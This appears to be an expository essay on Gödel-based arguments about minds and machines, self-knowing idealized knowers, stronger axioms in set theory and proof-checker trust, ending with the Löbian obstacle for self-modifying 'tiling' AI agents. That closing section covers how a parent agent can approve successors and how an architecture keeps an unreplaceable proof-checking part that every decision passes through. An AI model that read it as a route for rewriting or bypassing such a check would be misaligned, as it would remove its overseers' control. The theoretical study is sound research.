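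The statistician I. J. Good replied in *Human and Machine Logic* (1967, reprinted 2003) by imagining a person and a computer playing a game of one-upmanship. If the computer runs a program F that lists the theorems of a consistent theory, the person can write down the Gödel sentence for F, which F never prints. But finding this sentence is mechanical, so another program, C, can do it. Applying C repeatedly gives a series of stronger programs, and a single program, F_ω, can list the theorems of all of them by working on each in turn. F_ω is still finite, so C applies to it too.

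Good compares this to asking who made Zeus. Even if each Zeus has a maker with a higher number, and Zeus number ω made all the finitely numbered ones, one can still ask who made Zeus number ω.

To continue past ω, a program needs notations for ordinals, and by Turing's argument no program can list all of these notations. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander 2019) uses a notation system that makes the consequence for the game easy to see. A program counts as a notation if everything it prints is already a notation, and it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all those its outputs stand for. A program that prints nothing therefore stands for 0, and a program that prints only that program stands for 1.

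If a program M prints only notations for ordinals, then M is itself a notation for an ordinal greater than any that its outputs stand for. Someone who knows that M prints only notations can therefore beat M by naming M itself. But a second program can do the same if its programmer has built in the fact that M prints only notations.

Good believed that a sufficiently well-written program could get as far in transfinite counting as any person will. He argued that Lucas has no case unless he can describe how to improve any given program, and a programmer could presumably program any method Lucas describes. Good had once thought that a computer's finite internal storage would keep it from reaching some ordinals, but he withdrew this claim after learning of Claude Shannon's proof that a universal machine with an unlimited tape needs only one binary digit of internal storage.

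Good's dilemma is not quite conclusive, because people can have abilities they can't describe, and Turing's intuition would be one. But such an ability can still have a mechanical explanation and a limit. Lucas would need evidence that the human ability to recognise notations has no limit, and the fact that no program recognises them all isn't evidence of that.

### What Lucas's rejoinder needs

In a rejoinder to Good, Lucas answered that he had proposed a matching game, not a game of one-upmanship, which he agreed would end in a draw. The mechanist must specify a machine and claim that it equals a particular person in intellectual powers. The person refutes the claim by producing the machine's Gödel sentence. A second machine that can produce this sentence is irrelevant, because the mechanist didn't claim that the person was equal to that machine. If he now does, the person produces the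 second machine's Gödel sentence. Lucas calls this a "schema of refutation" that works against every specified machine.

This answers Good well, but it doesn't show that the schema always works. To know that the Gödel sentence of a machine M is true, Lucas has to know that M is consistent. That is easy if M lists the theorems of PA. But a serious proposal for a program equivalent to a human mathematician would be far more complicated, and he couldn't tell by inspecting it whether it ever contradicts itself. Suppose the mechanist is right, and M produces exactly the arithmetical sentences that Lucas can see to be true. Then M is consistent, but Lucas can't use its Gödel sentence to refute the mechanist, because he can't see that M is consistent. If he could, he would also see that its Gödel sentence is true.

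Lucas might assume that he is sound, meaning that everything he can see to be true is true, and infer that M is consistent from the mechanist's claim that he is equivalent to M. This gives him only the conditional "if I am equivalent to M, then M's Gödel sentence is true", which M may also be able to produce. To assert the Gödel sentence itself, he would have to know both that he is sound and that he is equivalent to M.

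The philosopher David Lewis thought that Lucas's critics had missed something true and important, and restated the argument in *Lucas against Mechanism* (first published in 1969). He considers "Lucas arithmetic", which extends PA by repeatedly adding consistency sentences. In a rejoinder to Lewis, Lucas summarises the objection as saying that he has shown that no Turing machine produces all of Lucas arithmetic, and that he would not be a Turing machine if he could produce it all himself. But he could go beyond PA without producing all of Lucas arithmetic. If we allow arbitrary descriptions of theories, Turing's completeness theorem implies that Lucas arithmetic contains every true Π_1 sentence. To produce all of it, Lucas would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, if it is true, and every other true Π_1 sentence. Someone who recognises many of these sentences but not all could still be a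 machine.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He accepted that a program can keep adding Gödel sentences, but stressed that no program can do so through all the computable ordinals, so going further always requires new insight. He concluded that mathematicians don't rely on an algorithm that they can know to be sound. In a 1995 review, Feferman found several mistakes in Penrose's logic, but didn't think these alone undermined the conclusion. He considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but wrote that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen this opinion. Even if Penrose's conclusion is right, mathematicians may be using a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound.

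### Knowing that one is a machine

We can make the two kinds of self-knowledge precise by adding an operator K to the language of arithmetic, where Kφ means "she knows φ". Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, gives the usual axioms for an idealized knower:

- She knows every logically valid sentence.
- If she knows φ and knows "if φ then ψ", she knows ψ.
- If she knows φ, then φ is true.
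- If she knows φ, she knows that she knows φ.

She also knows these axioms and the axioms of PA, including induction for formulas that contain K. Her self-trust is her knowledge of the third axiom. For each formula φ(x), she knows "for every x, if I know φ(x), then φ(x)". This resembles uniform reflection, but it is about whatever she knows and doesn't mention a particular theory or program.

The knower is a machine if some program lists exactly the sentences she knows. William Reinhardt distinguished two ways in which she might know this about herself. The difference is whether "there is a program e" comes before or after "she knows":

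A person knows which machine she is if there is a program e such that she knows that, for every x, she knows φ(x) if and only if e lists x. She knows that she is some machine if she knows that there is a program e such that, for every x, she knows φ(x) if and only if e lists x.

The claim that a person knows which machine she is can be stated as a scheme, with one instance for every formula φ(x). Reinhardt proved that this scheme contradicts the axioms of knowledge. We can see why by taking φ(x) to be "program x does not list the number x". If she knows her own code, she can find a program e that lists exactly those numbers x for which she knows that program x does not list x. If e listed its own number, she would know that e does not list it, and since whatever is known is true, e would not list it. So e does not list its own number. She can follow this argument, so she knows its conclusion,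 which means that e does list its own number, a contradiction.

She can reason as follows. If e lists e, then I know that e does not list e. Whatever I know is true, so e does not list e. This contradicts the assumption, so e does not list e. She has now proved this, so she knows it. But e lists every number n for which she knows that n does not list n, so e lists e, which is a contradiction.

Her reasoning here uses only half of what she was supposed to know about e, namely that she knows everything e lists as known to her. So if a program lists everything she knows, she can't even know that it lists only things she knows. Lucas faces this obstacle when the machine he is shown really is his equal.

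Reinhardt conjectured that a knower can consistently know that she is some machine, and Timothy Carlson proved it in 2000. The knower in his proof is a machine and knows that everything she knows is true. She also knows that some program lists her knowledge, but she doesn't know which program.

This is compatible with Löb's theorem, which applies to provability as defined by a particular program for listing the axioms. If e is the program that actually describes Carlson's knower, she has no proof that "I know φ" is equivalent to "e lists φ". She can therefore trust everything she knows without having a reflection principle for e.

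Adding the axioms of knowledge to PA doesn't let her prove any new arithmetical sentences. We can see this by erasing K wherever it occurs. The third axiom becomes "if φ, then φ", the other axioms about knowledge become equally trivial, and the induction axioms become ordinary induction axioms of PA. So trusting that "whatever I know is true" doesn't even let her prove Con(PA).

A person gains new theorems about numbers once she recognises that a program lists part of what she knows. Suppose she knows that, for every x, if PA proves φ(x), then she knows φ(x). Since whatever she knows is true, she obtains uniform reflection for PA, RFN(PA). She can then notice that she also knows whatever PA + RFN(PA) proves, which gives her the next stage of the progression. On this picture, she climbs the progression by identifying more and more of what she knows with the output of specific programs. If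 she is a machine, some program lists everything she knows, but she can never identify that program in this way.

### Knowing the code instead

Alexander's 2013 paper shows that a machine can know exactly which program it is if it gives up knowing that it is truthful. The construction uses axioms that include the first, second and fourth axioms of knowledge, the axioms of PA, and a statement that the machine knows φ(x) if and only if program number n lists x together with φ. Some program lists all the consequences of these axioms in this form, and by Kleene's recursion theorem we can choose n so that program n does this itself. If we interpret "the machine knows φ" as "φ follows from these axioms", all the axioms are true, and so is everything that follows from them. The machine is therefore truthful and knows its own code, but it doesn't know that it is truthful.

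We can't simply add "whatever I know is true" to the axioms. To check that this new axiom is true, we would have to show that all consequences of the axioms are true, and for that we would already need to know that the new axiom is true. Carlson needed a careful analysis of ordinals to get around this circularity. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) also attributes the difference in difficulty to the fact that Carlson's machines know they are truthful, while the machine that knows its own code doesn't know that it is truthful.

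| What a truthful machine knows about itself | Is it possible? | Shown by |
|---|---|---|
| That it is truthful and that some program lists its knowledge | Yes | Carlson |
| Which program lists its knowledge, but not that it is truthful | Yes | Alexander |
| Both that it is truthful and which program lists its knowledge | No | Reinhardt |

Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, states the impossibility without the notion of knowledge. A theory is untrue if it contains some mild axioms, schemes expressing its own truth, and schemes expressing that a specific program lists it. Here a theory is true if everything it asserts holds when we read its statements about provability as being about the theory itself.

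The conflict disappears when one machine knows these things about another. Alexander constructs infinite families of true theories, ordered so that there is no infinite descent. In one family, each theory states programs for every theory in the family, including itself, and states that the theories below it are true. In another, each theory also states that it is itself true, but it gives specific programs only for the theories below it.

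The 2019 paper connects this with Good's contest over ordinals. Suppose a machine A knows that another machine B is truthful and knows programs that list B's knowledge. Then A can find a program that prints all the numbers that B knows to be notations. Since A knows that B is truthful, it knows that this program prints only notations, and therefore that the program is itself a notation for a larger ordinal than any B knows. Lucas can outdo any machine that he understands and knows to be sound, but another machine can do the same, so this ability is no evidence that he isn't a machine.

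Alexander takes the same theorem as a reason to doubt that machines could keep designing more intelligent machines. A designer would presumably know its product's code and know that the product is truthful, so it would recognise larger ordinals than the product does. The argument measures intelligence by the ordinals a machine recognises, which leaves out most of what people mean by intelligence. It also assumes that the designer can establish that its product is truthful. Alexander mentions an exception, in which two machines design a third together and each keeps its part of the code secret from the other.

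### Trusting oneself without knowing one's code

Human mathematicians largely trust their own reasoning and don't know what program, if any, describes it. Carlson's theorem shows that an idealized reasoner in this position can be a machine, and can even know that she is one. So her confidence that she reasons soundly gives her no reason to think she isn't a machine.

Reinhardt's theorem doesn't rule out that scientists could one day show her a program, with excellent evidence that it lists exactly the theorems she can prove. The theorem applies to a single notion of knowledge, and here K covers only what she can prove, whereas the evidence about the program would be empirical. If she remained confident in her own soundness, she would have strong but non-mathematical grounds for believing that the program is consistent, and she might adopt its consistency as an axiom. She could then prove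 something the program doesn't list, so it would describe only how she reasoned before she saw it. That would take her one step up a progression, much as Lucas says a person can go, but a machine that received the same information and trusted it could do the same. She could instead treat the program as evidence that her reasoning is less reliable than she thought, for instance if it turned out to rely on a principle that she finds doubtful when she sees it written down.

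The theorems also assume that whatever the knower accepts is true. Real mathematicians sometimes accept false statements, so the third axiom fails if K stands for everything they believe. A person whose beliefs may be false or even inconsistent could believe both that a certain program describes her and that all her beliefs are true. To apply the results to her, we have to restrict K to what she would accept after correcting all her mistakes. Nobody knows how to write a program that generates those statements, and it isn't clear that her dispositions determine a definite set of them. Lucas's argument needs the same idealization, since he has to assume that the person in the matching game is consistent.

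## How mathematicians come to accept stronger axioms

Mathematicians have often added axioms to their theories, especially in set theory, so we can compare a progression with that history. A progression starts from a fixed theory and grows in separate stages, each named by a notation. If the starting theory is sound, so is every stage whose notation is in O.

Unlike a transfinite progression, mathematical practice did not start from a formal theory. People proved theorems about numbers for over two thousand years before Richard Dedekind and Giuseppe Peano wrote down axioms in the 1880s. Ernst Zermelo published axioms for set theory in 1908, and others extended them in the 1920s to what became ZFC. In *The Consistency Hierarchy Thesis*, Meadows (2025) considers ZFC adequate in practice as a foundation for present-day mathematics, but most mathematicians couldn't list its axioms. They learned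 from examples what a good proof looks like, and trusted such proofs before they trusted any theory.

### One inaccessible cardinal

Adding the axiom IC, "there is an inaccessible cardinal", to ZFC is the case that most resembles a step up in a progression of reflection principles. In ZFC, the sets form levels. V_0 is empty, V_(α+1) contains all subsets of V_α, and V_λ is the union of the earlier levels when λ is a limit ordinal. An uncountable cardinal κ is inaccessible if every set smaller than κ has fewer than κ subsets, and every union of fewer than κ sets, each smaller than κ, is smaller than κ. V_κ then satisfies all the axioms of ZFC, so ZFC + IC proves that ZFC is consistent.

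The usual argument for IC sounds like an appeal to self-trust. Someone who accepts ZFC believes that its axioms are true of all sets. She then reasons that the universe of sets is too large for any such description to single out, so the axioms should already hold at some level that is itself a set. Set theorists also call this idea reflection, although it concerns how levels resemble the universe rather than what can be proved.

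In one respect, IC goes far beyond a single step. ZFC + IC proves that, in the progression that starts from ZFC and adds uniform reflection, every stage at a notation in O is consistent. The proof shows by transfinite induction that for every notation a in O, everything that stage a proves is true in V_κ. If this holds for all the earlier stages, then the reflection axioms for those stages are true in V_κ, because V_κ has the same natural numbers as the universe and therefore the same proofs.

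In another respect, IC is weaker than one step of reflection. Local reflection for ZFC includes the axiom "if ZFC proves that there is no inaccessible cardinal, then there is none". If ZFC + IC proved this axiom, it would also prove that ZFC doesn't refute IC. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which it can't do. So IC guarantees that the theorems of ZFC are true in V_κ, but not that they are true of all sets.

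Trusting ZFC isn't enough to establish that an inaccessible cardinal exists (IC). Suppose the mathematician adds a truth predicate for the language of set theory and allows it in the axioms of ZFC. She can then prove that every theorem of ZFC is true, and that some level V_α satisfies the same sentences as the whole universe. But the smallest such α is the limit of a countable sequence of smaller ordinals, so it isn't inaccessible. To accept IC, she needs a further belief about how far the levels extend.

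### Grothendieck universes

Many mathematicians have used inaccessible cardinals without giving much thought to consistency. In the 1960s Alexander Grothendieck and his collaborators wanted to treat all groups, or all spaces of some kind, as a single object and then build larger objects from it. ZFC has no set of all groups, so they worked with universes, which are sets closed under the usual operations of set theory, and assumed that every set belongs to a universe. This is equivalent to assuming an inaccessible cardinal above every cardinal.

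Each universe belongs to a larger one, much as each stage of a progression adds a reflection principle for the one before. But a single axiom supplies all the universes, so nobody has to decide at each one whether to go on to the next. Mathematicians also adopted the axiom largely for convenience.

Fermat's last theorem, Turing's example of an open problem in 1939, shows how loosely people keep track of such assumptions. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, cites work that uses universes. Number theorists generally assumed that one could remove them, and people had accepted the theorem for years before Colin McLarty showed that the general machinery needs much less than ZFC.

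### Verifying a proof checker

With proof checkers, the move to stronger axioms is explicit. A proof checker is a program that checks formal proofs line by line. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison used his own checker, HOL Light, to try to settle whether it ever accepts a proof of a contradiction.

Every theorem in HOL Light has to pass through a kernel of about 400 lines of code. Its logic, HOL, has a type of truth values, an infinite type of individuals, and a type of functions from any type to any other. Since the second incompleteness theorem applies to HOL, Harrison proved two neighbouring results instead:

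- HOL with one new axiom proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

The new axiom is needed because HOL's types include an infinite type, the type of its subsets, the type of subsets of that, and so on. A model needs a set big enough to hold them all, and HOL doesn't prove that such a set exists. The axiom states that there is an uncountable cardinal ι such that 2^κ < ι whenever κ < ι. Ordinary set theory proves that such a cardinal exists, and the cardinal need not be inaccessible. In the second result all the basic types are finite, so any infinite set is big enough.

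Harrison's second result covers most of what could go wrong in practice. He reports that almost all bugs in implementations of HOL came from renaming variables, and that these bugs led to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. His model left out the rules for defining new constants and types and simplified the behaviour of the programming language. Later work added the missing rules and produced Candle, a verified implementation of HOL Light.

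HOL Light could also have accepted a false consistency proof because of a bug. Harrison answered that it would be a strange coincidence if a bug that nobody had met elsewhere turned up in this proof, and that the proof can be exported to another checker, Isabelle/HOL, which is unlikely to have the same bug.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built on Harrison's formalization to get a reflection principle for HOL. To do this, they assumed that a sufficiently large type exists, and tried to give this assumption the same content as the existence of an inaccessible cardinal.

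### Lean and Rocq

Much recent formal mathematics uses Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), whose logics are considerably stronger than HOL. Every type in Lean belongs to a universe, and each universe belongs to the next. In *Lean4Lean* (2025), Mario Carneiro recalls his earlier proof that Lean's type theory is consistent relative to ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals for each finite n.

Bresolin and Mamino point out in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that consistency alone wouldn't justify believing what Lean proves. Their example is ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), the counterpart of PA + ¬Con(PA). They therefore prove that Lean and set theory with inaccessible cardinals have the same theorems about numbers and sets of numbers. If someone proved the twin prime conjecture in Lean, a mathematician who accepts these cardinals should believe it.

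They describe the set theory as ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Their argument needs this to mean the union of the theories "ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals" for every finite n. Adding the single axiom "there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals" to ZFC gives a stronger theory, because it proves that the union is consistent. The difference is like that between T(ω) and T(ω+1). Proving Lean consistent requires going beyond the union.

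The programs themselves are only partly verified. Carneiro has written a second checker for Lean in Lean, which can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 30 percent more time than the original. He has proved only parts of this checker correct. His earlier work contained a proof that an expression has essentially only one type, but he has since found an error in it and now lists the statement as a conjecture. The consistency result doesn't depend on that statement. According to POPL's *Lean4Lean* (2026), a conference talk announcement, nobody had formalized the soundness proof for Lean's type theory by January 2026.

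Carneiro reports that MetaRocq, the corresponding project for Rocq, has proved more about its checker. But the checker can't yet handle Rocq's standard library, because it doesn't support some features of the language. The correctness proof also has to assume that computations in Rocq's type theory always end, since proving this would imply that Rocq is consistent.

Trying to prove a program correct can reveal errors before the proof is complete. When Carneiro could not prove one lemma about Lean's kernel, he traced the difficulty to a counter overflow that made it possible to prove two different universes equal.

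Ramana Kumar, Fallenstein's co-author, found a different bug in July 2026 and used it to construct a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing an odd number n by 3n + 1. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that both Lean and an independent checker called Nanoda accepted the proof. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, the release note for the repaired version, explains that Nanoda didn't have this bug. Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated bug in Nanoda.

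This weakens both of Harrison's answers as general reasons for trusting a checker. He was considering proofs that hit a bug by accident. Someone trying to get a false proof accepted will look for a bug to exploit, and a second checker may have one too. A consistency proof for Lean's type theory would not have helped either, since the error was not in the theory.

### Axioms accepted for their consequences

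Mathematicians also accept axioms for reasons that have little to do with trusting an earlier theory. In a 1947 essay on Cantor's continuum problem, Gödel suggested that an axiom might have so many verifiable consequences, and solve so many problems, that we would have to accept it much as we accept a well-established theory in physics, even if the concept of set didn't make it evident. Philosophers call such reasons extrinsic.

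Axioms of determinacy are a good example of axioms that nobody would arrive at by asking whether ZFC is sound. Let A be a set of infinite sequences of natural numbers. Two players take turns choosing natural numbers forever, and the first player wins if the resulting sequence is in A. Determinacy for a class of sets is the claim that, for every A in the class, one of the players has a winning strategy.

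Meadows describes why determinacy axioms are attractive. Nikolai Luzin had shown that sets of real numbers at the first level of a certain hierarchy are measurable, which means roughly that one can assign them a length. ZFC doesn't settle whether all sets at higher levels are measurable. Alexander Kechris and Donald Martin proved that determinacy at one level gives measurability at the next, which extends the classical theory as people had hoped. In the 1980s Martin and John Steel derived determinacy for the whole hierarchy from the existence of infinitely many Woodin cardinals, which are much larger than the first inaccessible. The two kinds of axiom had different motivations, so set theorists took the connection as support for both.

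Penelope Maddy recommends choosing axioms that let one interpret as many other theories as possible. Walsh explains that this advice could lead to a contradiction, because for some sentences φ, adding either φ or ¬φ to ZFC increases its strength. But all known examples are artificial. The theories that set theorists study for their own sake seem to form a single scale of consistency strength. Walsh quotes Steel's observation that no natural way known to set theorists of moving up this scale leads to disagreement about arithmetic.

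Large cardinals mark the points on this scale, roughly as notations mark the stages of a progression, but no rule generates the next large cardinal. Meadows stresses that the evidence for the scale is empirical, since nobody has precisely defined "natural theory" or even "large cardinal", and many expected comparisons remain unproved.

Many of these cardinals lie far beyond what reflecting on ZFC gives. A measurable cardinal, for example, exists exactly when there is a function j from the universe V into an inner model M (a class that contains all the ordinals and satisfies the axioms of set theory) that preserves the truth of every statement and moves at least one ordinal. Tait tried to derive larger cardinals from stronger forms of the idea that the universe resembles its levels. In 2009 Peter Koellner showed that some of Tait's principles are inconsistent and that the others don't even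 give a measurable cardinal.

### Five inconsistent proposals

Serious logicians have also proposed principles that turned out to be contradictory:

| Proposal | Contradiction found | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Gottlob Frege's *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, 1893 | Bertrand Russell, 1902 | Every concept has an extension, which is itself an object that concepts can apply to |
| Alonzo Church's logic, 1932, revised 1933 | Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser, 1935 | Any expression can apply to any expression, including itself |
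| W. V. Quine's *Mathematical Logic*, 1940 | Rosser, 1942 (also Roger Lyndon) | Definitions of sets may refer to all classes, so the ordinals form a set |
| Per Martin-Löf's type theory, 1971 | Jean-Yves Girard, 1972 | One type contains all types, including itself |
| William Reinhardt's cardinals, 1967 | Kenneth Kunen, 1971 | The axiom of choice rules them out |

Russell's paradox arises in Frege's system because the concept "extension that does not fall under its own concept" also has an extension. In an appendix to his second volume, Frege proposed a weaker law, which later turned out to imply that there is only one object.

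Haskell Curry found a simple way to derive a contradiction in logics like Church's. For any sentence φ, one can build an expression X that equals "if X, then φ". If X holds, then so does "if X, then φ", and therefore φ. This argument proves "if X, then φ", which is X itself, so φ follows. Löb's original proof of his theorem uses almost the same construction, with a sentence equivalent to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". In PA, the argument proves φ only when PA also proves □φ → φ, so it does not prove every φ.

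Set theorists had obtained larger and larger cardinals by requiring the class M to contain more and more of V. Reinhardt, whose work on knowledge appeared in the previous section, proposed taking M to be V itself. Kunen's argument against this relies on a consequence of the axiom of choice. For any infinite cardinal λ, there is a function f that assigns an ordinal below λ to each countably infinite set of ordinals below λ. If A is any set of λ ordinals below λ, then f takes every value below λ on the countably infinite subsets of A.

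Let κ be the first ordinal that j moves, and let λ be the limit of κ, j(κ), j(j(κ)) and so on. Then j(λ) = λ. Since j preserves truth, j(f) has the same property as f. Let A be the set of all j(α) with α below λ. Then j(f) takes the value κ on some countably infinite subset s of A. Since s equals j(t) for some countably infinite t, κ = j(f)(j(t)) = j(f(t)). But no ordinal has κ as its image, because j leaves the ordinals below κ unchanged and sends all others above κ. Nobody knows whether Reinhardt's cardinals are consistent with set theory without choice.

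Two of these logicians even had general arguments that would have implied their systems were consistent. Frege argued that every expression in his system denotes something. Martin-Löf had a proof that all computations in his theory end, but its informal reasoning relied on the same kind of assumption about types as the theory. A soundness proof depends on the principles used in it, so if we trust the theory because we trust those principles, the proof gives little protection against an error in them.

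### Trust that can be withdrawn

In a sound progression starting from PA, a mathematician who is 99 percent sure that PA is sound should be at least as sure of every stage whose notation she knows to be in O, since the soundness of PA implies the soundness of that stage. By contrast, confidence in large cardinal axioms usually falls as the cardinals get larger. Few set theorists worry about inaccessible cardinals, but there is less agreement about the axioms just short of the one Kunen refuted.

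A progression also has no way to take back an axiom. Reflection wouldn't have repaired Frege's system, because an inconsistent theory already proves all its reflection axioms. After contradictions were found in Frege's system and in later ones by Church, Martin-Löf and Quine, people looked for the faulty assumption in each and kept much of the rest. Church's theory of functions survived as the lambda calculus, which Turing used for his ordinal notations. Martin-Löf replaced the type of all types with a series of universes, much like those in Lean. In 1950 Hao Wang repaired Quine's system and showed that the new version is consistent if Quine's other set theory, New Foundations, is consistent.

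Randall Holmes later gave a consistency proof for New Foundations, and Sky Wilshaw finished checking it in Lean in 2024. Determining which axioms the proof needs is harder. A contributor to the Zulip Chat Archive of discussions among Lean users notes that Lean's list of the axioms used in a proof doesn't measure the proof's strength. Lean would list no axioms for a constructive proof that PA is consistent. Counting universes might give a bound of about eleven inaccessible cardinals, far more than Holmes thought his proof required. So even when a computer has checked every step of a proof, people may not be able to say which stage of a progression they have reached.

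The difficulty here is to describe what one already accepts, whereas Good's contest depended on naming ever larger ordinals. Franzen (2003), in *Inexhaustibility*, starts from the fact that if we recognise a system of axioms as correct, we can properly extend it by adding the statement that it is consistent. This suggests that mathematical knowledge is inexhaustible. It also means we can't say how far our acceptance extends. As with Brauer's mathematical certainty, any list of axioms that a mathematician recognised as correct would leave out its own consistency, which she also accepts.

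The theorems about knowing machines allow that someone else might correctly describe what a mathematician accepts, if there is a definite theory to describe. But which axioms she would accept depends on the arguments and applications she comes across, and on whether anyone finds a contradiction. Before Russell's letter of 1902, a list of what Frege accepted would have included the law that made his system inconsistent.

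## Tiling agents and descending levels of trust

A mathematician may be unable to say which axioms she accepts, but the designers of a machine that acts only on formal proofs write its axioms into its program. Löb's theorem applies to such lists of axioms, which makes it hard for the machine to justify changing its program or building another machine.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They call an agent "tiling" if its decision rule approves building agents with nearly the same design and similar goals, so that the design can repeat from one generation to the next. An agent that rewrites its own program is a special case, because it in effect builds its own replacement.

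*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes an earlier version of the idea that a program could rewrite itself based on a proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, changes any part of its own code once it proves that the change raises expected utility. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ask what such a proof must contain if the new program will then make its own decisions.

### The parent's proof

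In the simplest version of their model, an agent reasons in a theory T, which contains PA and describes the agent's surroundings. It has a goal G, which every outcome either meets or fails to meet, and it follows this rule:

> Perform an action only after finding a proof in T that the action achieves the goal.

One possible action is to build a second agent, the child, with the same goal and the same rule. Suppose the goal is that a certain vault stays shut, so that a child that does nothing causes no problem, and suppose the child acts at most once. Let φ(b) be the formula "if the child performs action b, the vault stays shut". The parent may build the child only if it can prove that the vault will then stay shut. It could try to argue as follows:

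1. For every action b, the child performs b only if T proves φ(b). (The parent can see this from the child's program.)
2. Suppose the child performs b. Then T proves φ(b).
3. If T proves φ(b), then φ(b).
4. So φ(b) holds and, since the child performs b, the vault stays shut.
5. This argument works for every b, so the vault stays shut whatever the child does.

Line 3 is an instance of uniform reflection for T, and the parent reasons in T. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 3 for a particular action only if it already proves φ(b) for that action. The parent can therefore complete the argument only if it can prove for each action that the vault would stay shut, and in that case it doesn't need line 3.

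The trouble is clearest when b is the action of opening the vault. The parent knows that b would not leave the vault shut, so it has to prove that the child won't do b. Suppose the child opens the vault exactly when T proves that this would leave the vault shut. Then "the child will not open the vault" is equivalent in T to its own unprovability, like Gödel's sentence γ. If T is consistent, it doesn't prove this sentence, so the child is safe because it never opens the vault, but the parent cannot prove this.

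This problem affects even an agent that only wants to move its program to a faster computer. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. They find that the problem keeps such an agent from justifying even obviously safe rewrites. By the same reasoning, it can't justify leaving a decision for itself to make tomorrow.

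### Checking proofs and trusting a prover

The parent could avoid line 3 by working out in advance what the child will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rule this out with what they call the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. If the child is to be smarter than its parent, the parent can't predict its specific actions and has to reason about all of them in general terms. Limiting the child to proofs of some fixed length doesn't help much either, because although the parent could then in principle go through all the possible proofs beforehand, it would be doing the child's thinking for it.

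Weaver took up the problem in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). His objection to Γ0 also concerned trusting a system one hasn't fully surveyed. He points out that giving another agent general permission to act is harder than accepting its judgment that one particular action is justified. He considers letting the second agent think but not act, which could mean limiting what parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

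In the simplest arrangement of this kind, the child searches for proofs and hands each one to the parent, which checks it and acts. Löb's theorem causes no difficulty here, because the parent only has to trust proofs it has checked. The machine can improve its search methods any number of times, but it can never replace the part that checks proofs and acts, and every decision has to go through that part. The obstacle remains if an agent is to hand over control completely.

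### Building from a higher level

The parent can use line 3 if its theory is stronger than the child's. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff write T+1 for T plus reflection for T, T+2 for T+1 plus reflection for T+1, and T+ω for the union of T+n over all finite n. If T is PA, these theories are the stages T(1), T(2) and T(ω) of the progression based on uniform reflection.

The parent needs uniform reflection because line 3 has to cover every b, and a child that can write messages or programs has infinitely many possible actions. If the child had only finitely many, local reflection would be enough, since the parent could use a separate axiom for each action.

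If the child reasons in T(0), an agent that reasons in T(1) has line 3 as an axiom and can approve the child. In general, an agent at level α can build one at level β exactly when β is below α, because T(α) then contains uniform reflection for T(β). Otherwise, T(β) includes T(α), and reflection for T(β) would imply that T(α) is consistent, which T(α) doesn't prove.

Since there is no infinite descending sequence of ordinals, every chain of successors built in this way is finite. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) likewise describes the Löbian obstacle as the need for a sequence of weaker and weaker theories. An agent at level 0 can still act, but it cannot approve any successor in the progression. (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found constructions that avoid the finite limit, though these have odd features of their own.)

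### An agent at level ω

An agent at level ω can build a child at any finite level, however high, but the level it chooses limits how many generations can follow. If it builds a child at level 1,000,000, the child can have a successor at level 999,999, and so on down to 0, which allows at most a million further generations.

An agent at level ω might try to leave the choice open by building a child whose level depends on how many rewrites later turn out to be necessary. To approve this child, it would have to prove the general statement that reflection holds for T(n) for every n. T(ω) proves reflection for each T(n) separately, but the general statement amounts to reflection for T(ω) itself. An agent at level ω+1 could approve such a child, or it could build an ordinary child at level ω and let that child choose.

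An agent at a larger ordinal can postpone the choice of a finite level for longer. An agent at ω·2 can build a child at ω+n for any finite n, which gives its descendants n generations before one reaches ω and has to choose. An agent at ω² can build a child at ω·k+n, and so decides how many choices of this kind its descendants will have. As in a Goodstein sequence, the numbers can become enormous, but the ordinal decreases at every step.

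The finite limit may not matter much in practice. A first child at level 10^100 could have more successors than any machine will ever need, and neighbouring levels that high hardly differ in practical use. A more serious restriction is that theories can only get weaker from parent to child. An agent at level 1 can prove that a machine will always finish running through the Goodstein sequence from any number a visitor types in. Its child at level 0 cannot prove this, so the child may have to refuse an action that its parent would have taken. However much the agents learn about mathematics, none can approve a successor that reasons with stronger axioms, as set theorists did when they began to use inaccessible cardinals.

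### Climbing and descending

The mathematician of the earlier sections and the agent that builds successors use the same progression in opposite directions:

| | Climbing mathematician | Descending agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it trusts | The theory she already uses | The theory its successor will use |
| When it needs the trust | Before adding a reflection principle to a theory she has accepted | Before building the successor |
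| What the ordinal measures | How much reflection she has added so far | How much trust it can still pass on |
| What happens at a limit | She has to accept all the earlier stages together, under one notation | It has to choose one of the earlier stages |
| What remains at the end | No last stage, unless she must first prove that each notation is good | An agent at level 0 that can approve no successor |

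The agent doesn't move up the progression as the mathematician does, because its rule allows a change only if its current theory proves that the change is safe. If it reasons in T(α), adding uniform reflection for T(α) would move it to level α+1, but T(α) doesn't prove that this is safe. The mathematician has no such rule and adds the principle because she trusts T(α). If she accepted only what she had already proved, she couldn't move up either.

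The designers could instead program the agent to add a reflection principle at any time, without requiring a proof. But if it can do this any finite number of times, it can eventually prove every theorem of T(ω), so it is in effect at level ω from the start. It still couldn't approve a child that adds reflection principles in the same way, just as another program could still outdo F_ω in Good's contest.

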